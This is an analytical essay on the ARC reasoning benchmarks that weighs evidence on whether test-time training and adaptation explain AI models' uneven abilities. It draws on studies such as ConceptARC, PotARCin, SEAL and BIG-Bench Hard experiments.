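The claim that training raised scores is the safest of the five. Every team that ran a system with and without training measured a gain of 7 to 30 points. The other four claims depend on explanations that each have alternatives.

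### Why the fixed models failed

ConceptARC gives the clearest early evidence, because its designers meant every puzzle to be easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports overall accuracy of 91% for people, 25% for GPT-4 and 52% for the program that won the first Kaggle contest. GPT-4 had the solved examples in its prompt and the puzzles require almost no knowledge, so the natural explanation is that the model could not work out a rule from examples.

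The program's 52% fits poorly with that explanation, because the program solved twice as many of these puzzles as GPT-4 by brute-force search, without learning anything. Greenblatt's result fits even less well, since having GPT-4o write and test programs raised its score severalfold without any change to the model. GPT-4o could hardly have written programs for rules it was unable to find, so "could not learn" is too strong. It usually did not find the rule when it had to answer at once.

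A defender of the argument can reply that search and written reasoning are also forms of adaptation, and that the early models failed because they did so little work on each puzzle. This version fits the evidence much better, and it would explain why models that reason first overtook models that answer immediately. But "adaptation" now covers retraining a network, searching through programs and thinking for longer. Since almost any extra effort on a problem would count, the claim is harder to refute but explains less.

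### From a higher score to a missing ingredient

The success of test-time training is weak evidence that a lack of adaptation caused the model's failures, just as aspirin's relief of a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. The training may have helped by making the model more precise with rules it had already partly learned, and it may have worked only because of earlier training.

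Cole and Osman, who did more than anyone to bring test-time training to ARC, call practice on ARC-like puzzles indispensable. They say the model learns habits from practice rather than memorising answers. It comes to expect a simple rule, to check a guess against every example, and to treat each input and output grid as a pair. Without these habits, it would spend much of its processing on discovering how the puzzles work. Cole and Osman suspect that long practice settles the habits into the network's early layers, which leaves room for the new features that test-time training creates. This hypothesis is based on other researchers' findings about how features move between layers during training, and it fits Cole and Osman's own results, in which test-time training helped the fully prepared model most. If they are right, models needed both practice and adaptation to do well on ARC, and neither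 would have helped much alone.

Berman's program-writing system roughly matched the ARChitects in 2024 without updating any weights, and fixed-weight models have since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1. If the lack of weight updates had caused the early failures, systems without them should have kept failing.

The best reply again defines adaptation broadly, as substantial work on each puzzle, whether by training, searching or reasoning. All the systems that reached 50% on the hidden puzzles did such work, and it seems to have been necessary. It was not sufficient, because the ARChitects' 2024 system trained on every puzzle and still solved almost nothing in ARC-AGI-2.

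Vahdati and colleagues reach a similarly mixed view. They call test-time adaptation a critical success factor, but conclude that reasoning "remains knowledge-bound" because the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%. They also report that solvers of every type scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, which they take as a sign of a shared weakness in combining rules. The drop was often much larger. The ARChitects' score fell more than twentyfold and the Tiny Recursive Model's more than fivefold. Both adapt to the puzzles by training on their examples, so that kind of adaptation didn't prevent the drop.

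### Whether a right answer means that the system learned the rule

The argument assumes that a model that solves a puzzle has learned the puzzle's rule, but ARC's scoring can't confirm that. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues tested three reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on ConceptARC with the grids written as digits. They asked each model to state its rule in words as well as produce the grid. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples at all.

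In one puzzle that shows a row of colours, a person wrote roughly that the answer is the colour in the middle, which is correct. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them by number, and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gave the right answer, but it depends on the arbitrary choice of which digit stands for which colour.

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and from Gemini were paired with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Four annotators independently classified a sample of 192 rules and agreed about 85% of the time, which is respectable for this kind of judgement. The human figure is less certain because roughly 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids were unclear or missing. If all of those counted as unintended, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is very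 unlikely, but the true gap between people and o3 may be smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures while the models received digits, which encourage numerical shortcuts, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would use such shortcuts too. The researchers acknowledge this but say they are challenging the assumption that a high score shows humanlike reasoning, which fails either way.

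A model that finds an unintended rule has still worked something out from the examples, and so has adapted. But the point of a rule is to apply it to new cases, and Claude's rule would give the wrong answer for any row whose middle colour was not second in its sorted list.

*PotARCin* tests reuse directly. Its designers took the 400 public training puzzles and assembled programs that generate new examples of each rule and check answers. Given only the demonstration pairs, a model has to do five things:

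- write a Python program that carries out the rule;
- decide which of five new pairs follow it;
- invent a fresh pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output grid to an input that would produce it.

In a falling-blocks puzzle, working backwards would mean drawing some arrangement of loose blocks that would settle into the given heap.

Five models from early 2026 produced the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Kimi K2.5 by 24 points on output grids, but the two passed all five tests about equally often. On 50 newly written puzzles, no model passed all five tests on more than 8%.

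Some of this drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than independence predicts, because easy puzzles tend to be easy in every format. To separate this effect from a real weakness, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and repeated the tests. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and five repeats of a single test did so in 20.2%. Testing a rule in several ways therefore exposed failures in about five percentage points more trials, but most of the failures would have appeared from repetition alone. They reflect unreliability more than a gap between one use of a rule and another.

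The researchers put more weight on inconsistency. When a model had written a correct program but got another of the tests wrong, its wrong answer matched its own program's output only 21% of the time. The researchers read this as models contradicting rules they had stated correctly. But a wrong answer always disagrees with a fully correct program, so a low figure was almost guaranteed. The matches probably come from programs that passed the checks but were wrong on some other input. The mistakes themselves do count against the models, because they occurred on puzzles whose rule the models could write down.

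*PotARCin* has no human scores for the five tests, and the team confirmed only that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each new puzzle. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. The results therefore show that a correct grid overstates what these models can do with a rule, but they don't measure how far the models fall short of people.

Neither study covers a system that trains on each puzzle. The nearest evidence comes from Vision ARC, whose updated network often solved some of a ConceptARC puzzle's test inputs but missed others.

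Kim and Kim (2026) propose a more informative test in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*. They separate adapting across tasks (reusing an idea on a new problem) from adapting within a task (revising a guess when the evidence changes). To test the first, an examiner alters a puzzle in a controlled way. If the blocks change colour and position, the solver should still apply the same rule. If the examples now show blocks rising, the blocks in its answer should rise too. A solver that passes only the first check may be ignoring the examples, and one that passes only the second may be unstable.

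To test revision within a task, the examiner makes two copies of the solver's history at some point and continues one with a counterexample, such as a grey block that didn't fall, and the other with something irrelevant. A solver that revises should change the part of its rule that concerns grey blocks, and only in the first copy. Both copies get the same computing budget, because a solver can also recover from a mistake by making independent guesses until one works. This is a legitimate way to solve a puzzle, but it isn't learning from the counterexample. Kim and Kim have worked out the method but haven't run it on a range of models, so we don't know how the 2024 solvers or today's reasoning models would do.

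### Test-time training outside ARC

The best evidence on whether the ARC results carry over to other tasks comes from Akyürek and colleagues. They applied test-time training to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The model scored 40.9% with no examples and 50.5% with ten solved examples in the prompt. Training on those ten examples raised the score to 57.8%, a gain of 7.3 points.

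This was a harder trial of the method than ARC. The model had no preparatory training on similar tasks, and sentences have no equivalent of rotating a grid. The program could therefore only hold out one example at a time and shuffle the rest, which it did 40 times per task. Shuffling contributed about two of the 7.3 points. As on ARC, training on single question-and-answer pairs did much worse, gaining only one point over prompting.

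| Change in accuracy from training | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Up by 5 points or more | Closing brackets correctly (Dyck Languages), spotting humorous changes to names (Ruin Names), recommending films, ordering adjectives, dates, geometric shapes, sarcasm, sequences of events, tracking seven swapped objects |
| Up by 2 to 5 points | Counting objects, tracking three or five swapped objects |
| Within 2 points | Thirteen tasks, including arithmetic, sorting words, logical deduction and navigation |
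| Down by 2 to 5 points | Questions about a table of penguins |
| Down by 5 points or more | Evaluating logical expressions (85.7% to 80.4%) |

The average doesn't show how concentrated the gains were. Akyürek and colleagues report gains of 20 to 50 points on the bracket and name tasks, so those two alone would account for between a fifth and half of the total gain across all 27.

Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training helps when a task follows a structural pattern and helps little when it needs step-by-step calculation. The drop on logical expressions and the lack of change on arithmetic fit this, but the gain on tracking seven swapped objects doesn't, since that task also has to be worked through one swap at a time. They say the cause remains an open question. The model also answered without writing out any reasoning. On the calculation tasks, letting it reason first might have helped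 more than training did, but the experiment didn't compare the two.

A single adapter trained on all 27 tasks together did better than separate adapters, whereas sharing an adapter had hurt performance on the ARC puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues explain that instructions make verbal tasks easy to tell apart, and that training on one often helps with another. For example, training on logical deduction with five objects also improved deduction with three. This is a small sign that learning can usefully carry over between tasks. Test-time training on ARC prevents this by restoring the original weights after each puzzle.

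*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) trains a model to direct its own adaptation. Engineers usually decide which transformed copies to make and how to train on them. In this system, called SEAL, the model proposes those choices itself, and the paper calls each proposal a self-edit. For every practice puzzle, the model produced 15 self-edits, and the researchers applied each one separately to get 15 updated models. They then reinforced only the self-edits whose updated model solved the puzzle's test input.

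After this practice, 72.5% of the model's self-edits on new puzzles led to a correct answer, up from 20%. That is a large improvement in choosing how to adapt, but the experiment used only 11 puzzles for practice and eight for evaluation. The researchers had also picked puzzles that they knew a small Llama model could solve with the best test-time training settings. The 72.5% therefore measures how well the model finds good settings when they exist, not how often adaptation would succeed on puzzles in general or on other kinds of task.

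So test-time training sometimes helps elsewhere, but at least one gap on a task humans find easy has a cause other than a lack of adaptation. When Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave o3 the ConceptARC puzzles as digits, it solved 77.1% at medium effort. When they gave it the same puzzles as pictures, which is how people see them, it solved 5.6%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 improved to 29.2% when it could run image-processing code. With that code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so it often found the rule for a puzzle it then got wrong. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may read images better, but this example refutes the claim that all such gaps come from failing to learn a rule.

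Training on pictures might close this gap as well, since Vision ARC does well on grids it processes as images. But closing the gap that way wouldn't prove what caused it, and counting that training as adaptation would stretch the term to mean any further training that works.

### What ARC supplies and most work does not

ARC puzzles are unusually easy to train on. Each comes with solved examples that have one exact answer, so the program can compute an error for every cell. The puzzles' symmetries are known in advance, so a program can turn three examples into hundreds by transforming them. Without these transformed copies, most of the gain in Akyürek and colleagues' ablation disappeared. The contest also gives the solver minutes of computing for each puzzle, with no other task to run.

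Suppose a housing association without these things uses a model to draft replies to tenants who complain about repairs, and a new manager thinks the replies sound defensive. The association has 2,000 old letters on file, but nobody has marked the good ones, and most have the tone the manager dislikes. Training on them would teach the model that tone. There is also no exact answer to compare a draft with, since many different letters would do. The usual training loss penalises a good letter for using different words from the one on file.

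Symmetries are no easier to find. Changing the tenant's name doesn't affect whether a reply is good, but moving the complaint from June to December makes a broken boiler an emergency, which needs a different reply. The letters also keep arriving, and the manager's comments on Monday's replies should improve Tuesday's. A program that discards its update after each letter would need her to repeat those comments. A new clerk would ask her what she meant, show her a draft and remember the answer.

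The manager could fix some of this by rewriting ten letters herself. The BIG-Bench Hard experiment also used ten examples, and it shows that gains are possible without symmetries. Other work already resembles ARC. For example, programmers often have tests that their code must pass, and accountants can check whether their columns balance.

ARC Prize takes a similar view. In its review of 2025, Mike Knoop, who founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that AI can reliably automate a kind of task, without new science, when the underlying model has enough knowledge of the field and the task gives feedback that a program can check. But collecting the knowledge and building the checks costs money and skilled labour, and he judged that many, perhaps most, of the problems AI could in principle handle were not yet worth the expense. If he is right, AI ability will stay uneven, and where the gaps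 remain will depend partly on where people spend money to close them.

### Whether adaptation would make ability even

Even if a lack of adaptation explains most of the gaps, adding it would make ability more even only if it helped most where models lag furthest behind people. The measured gains don't follow that pattern, and adaptation itself seems to be uneven. Cole and Osman's best-prepared model gained the most from fine-tuning, so adaptation widened the differences between their models. On BIG-Bench Hard, training greatly improved performance on a few tasks, did little on about half and hurt it on two.

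A solver can also match people's average score without matching their abilities. Li and colleagues' combined system came close to the human average by solving a different set of tasks, and its ability was still uneven.

The strongest evidence that adaptation evens out AI ability comes from the best recent models, which have nearly saturated all three versions of ARC. The gap between these models and people has closed on these tests, and some kind of per-puzzle effort accompanied that progress. We would expect this if adaptation evens out ability, but also if laboratories had practised heavily on ARC-like material and each new version had drawn attention, money and training data to the weakness it exposed. Choosing between these explanations would require looking at easy tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark, and those tasks have no scores.

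These objections apply less to a more modest conclusion, that when a task has a few good examples and checkable answers, letting a system work on that task will often narrow the gap, sometimes by a lot. This conclusion doesn't cover tasks without examples or checks, which include much of what people do easily.

### Rival accounts of what is missing

Chollet treats adaptation as central, in line with his definition of intelligence. In a statement ARC Prize quotes, he says we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard. By that criterion, this kind of unevenness ends when AGI arrives. His account of o3 shows that he doesn't tie adaptation to weight updates.

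At the end of 2025, Knoop found it strange that the reasoning of AI systems depends so heavily on what they know, because he thinks human reasoning isn't bound to knowledge in this way. He thought progress would need new ideas for separating the two. The difference is presumably one of degree, since people also reason better about familiar things. But if he is right, patchy knowledge explains AI's uneven ability more directly than a lack of adaptation does, and a system that adapted efficiently could manage with less knowledge.

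Cole and Osman make the strongest case for changing the weights. They point to earlier research on learning image categories from a few examples, where methods meant to learn each new task turned out to rely mostly on general features learned beforehand. They think ARC's rules vary too much for this to work, so a solver has to build new abstractions while working on a puzzle, and that a neural network together with its training procedure is the best tool known for doing so. One objection is that deep learning is known for succeeding with enormous datasets, while an ARC puzzle has about three examples. They respond with the augmentation and long practice described above, which few other domains allow so easily. They present the method as a guide to reasoning in unfamiliar domains generally, but they tested it only on ARC.

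Others think the important thing is learning that lasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, that language models are less useful than their abilities suggest because they don't improve on the job. People, he argued, are valuable largely because they build up context, notice their mistakes and get better with practice. A model may learn a user's preferences during a session and lose them when it ends. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has to play without having practised.

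On this view, test-time training on ARC is the wrong model of adaptation, because the solver discards what it has learned and ARC doesn't reward keeping it. *Continual-ARC* (2026) proposes to change this by turning the three versions of ARC into a lifelong stream of tasks. Standard ARC tests each rule in a single episode, so a score can't distinguish a memorised answer from a skill the system has kept. For the ARC-AGI-1 track, RE-ARC's generators supply a fresh example of any training puzzle on demand, so a rule can return later with different grids. The score is the share of a feedback budget that the solver uses on each example, and a failure counts as using all of it. A system that has kept a skill should need less feedback when the rule returns.

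A fourth group expects training in advance to be enough. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, then researchers at Anthropic, argued on Patel's podcast in 2025 that existing methods could automate white-collar tasks within about five years even if progress on the algorithms stopped, because collecting data on each job would be worth the cost. Patel disagreed, partly because so much of a job consists of details nobody has written down. A more ambitious version of this group's view is that varied training teaches a model to learn. Cole and Osman cite a 2022 study by Louis Kirsch and colleagues in which ordinary transformers, trained on a large and varied enough set of tasks, stopped memorising them and began to learn new ones from the prompt.

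The ARC results since 2024 support this group's view more than the view that weight updates are essential. Fixed-weight models overtook the test-time training systems on all three versions, and GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games by reasoning and keeping notes. Patel's objection is harder to settle with these results. The housing association's clerk has to remember what the manager said for as long as she works there, while Astra had to remember what it had found out only for the length of one game, which takes a person about seven minutes.
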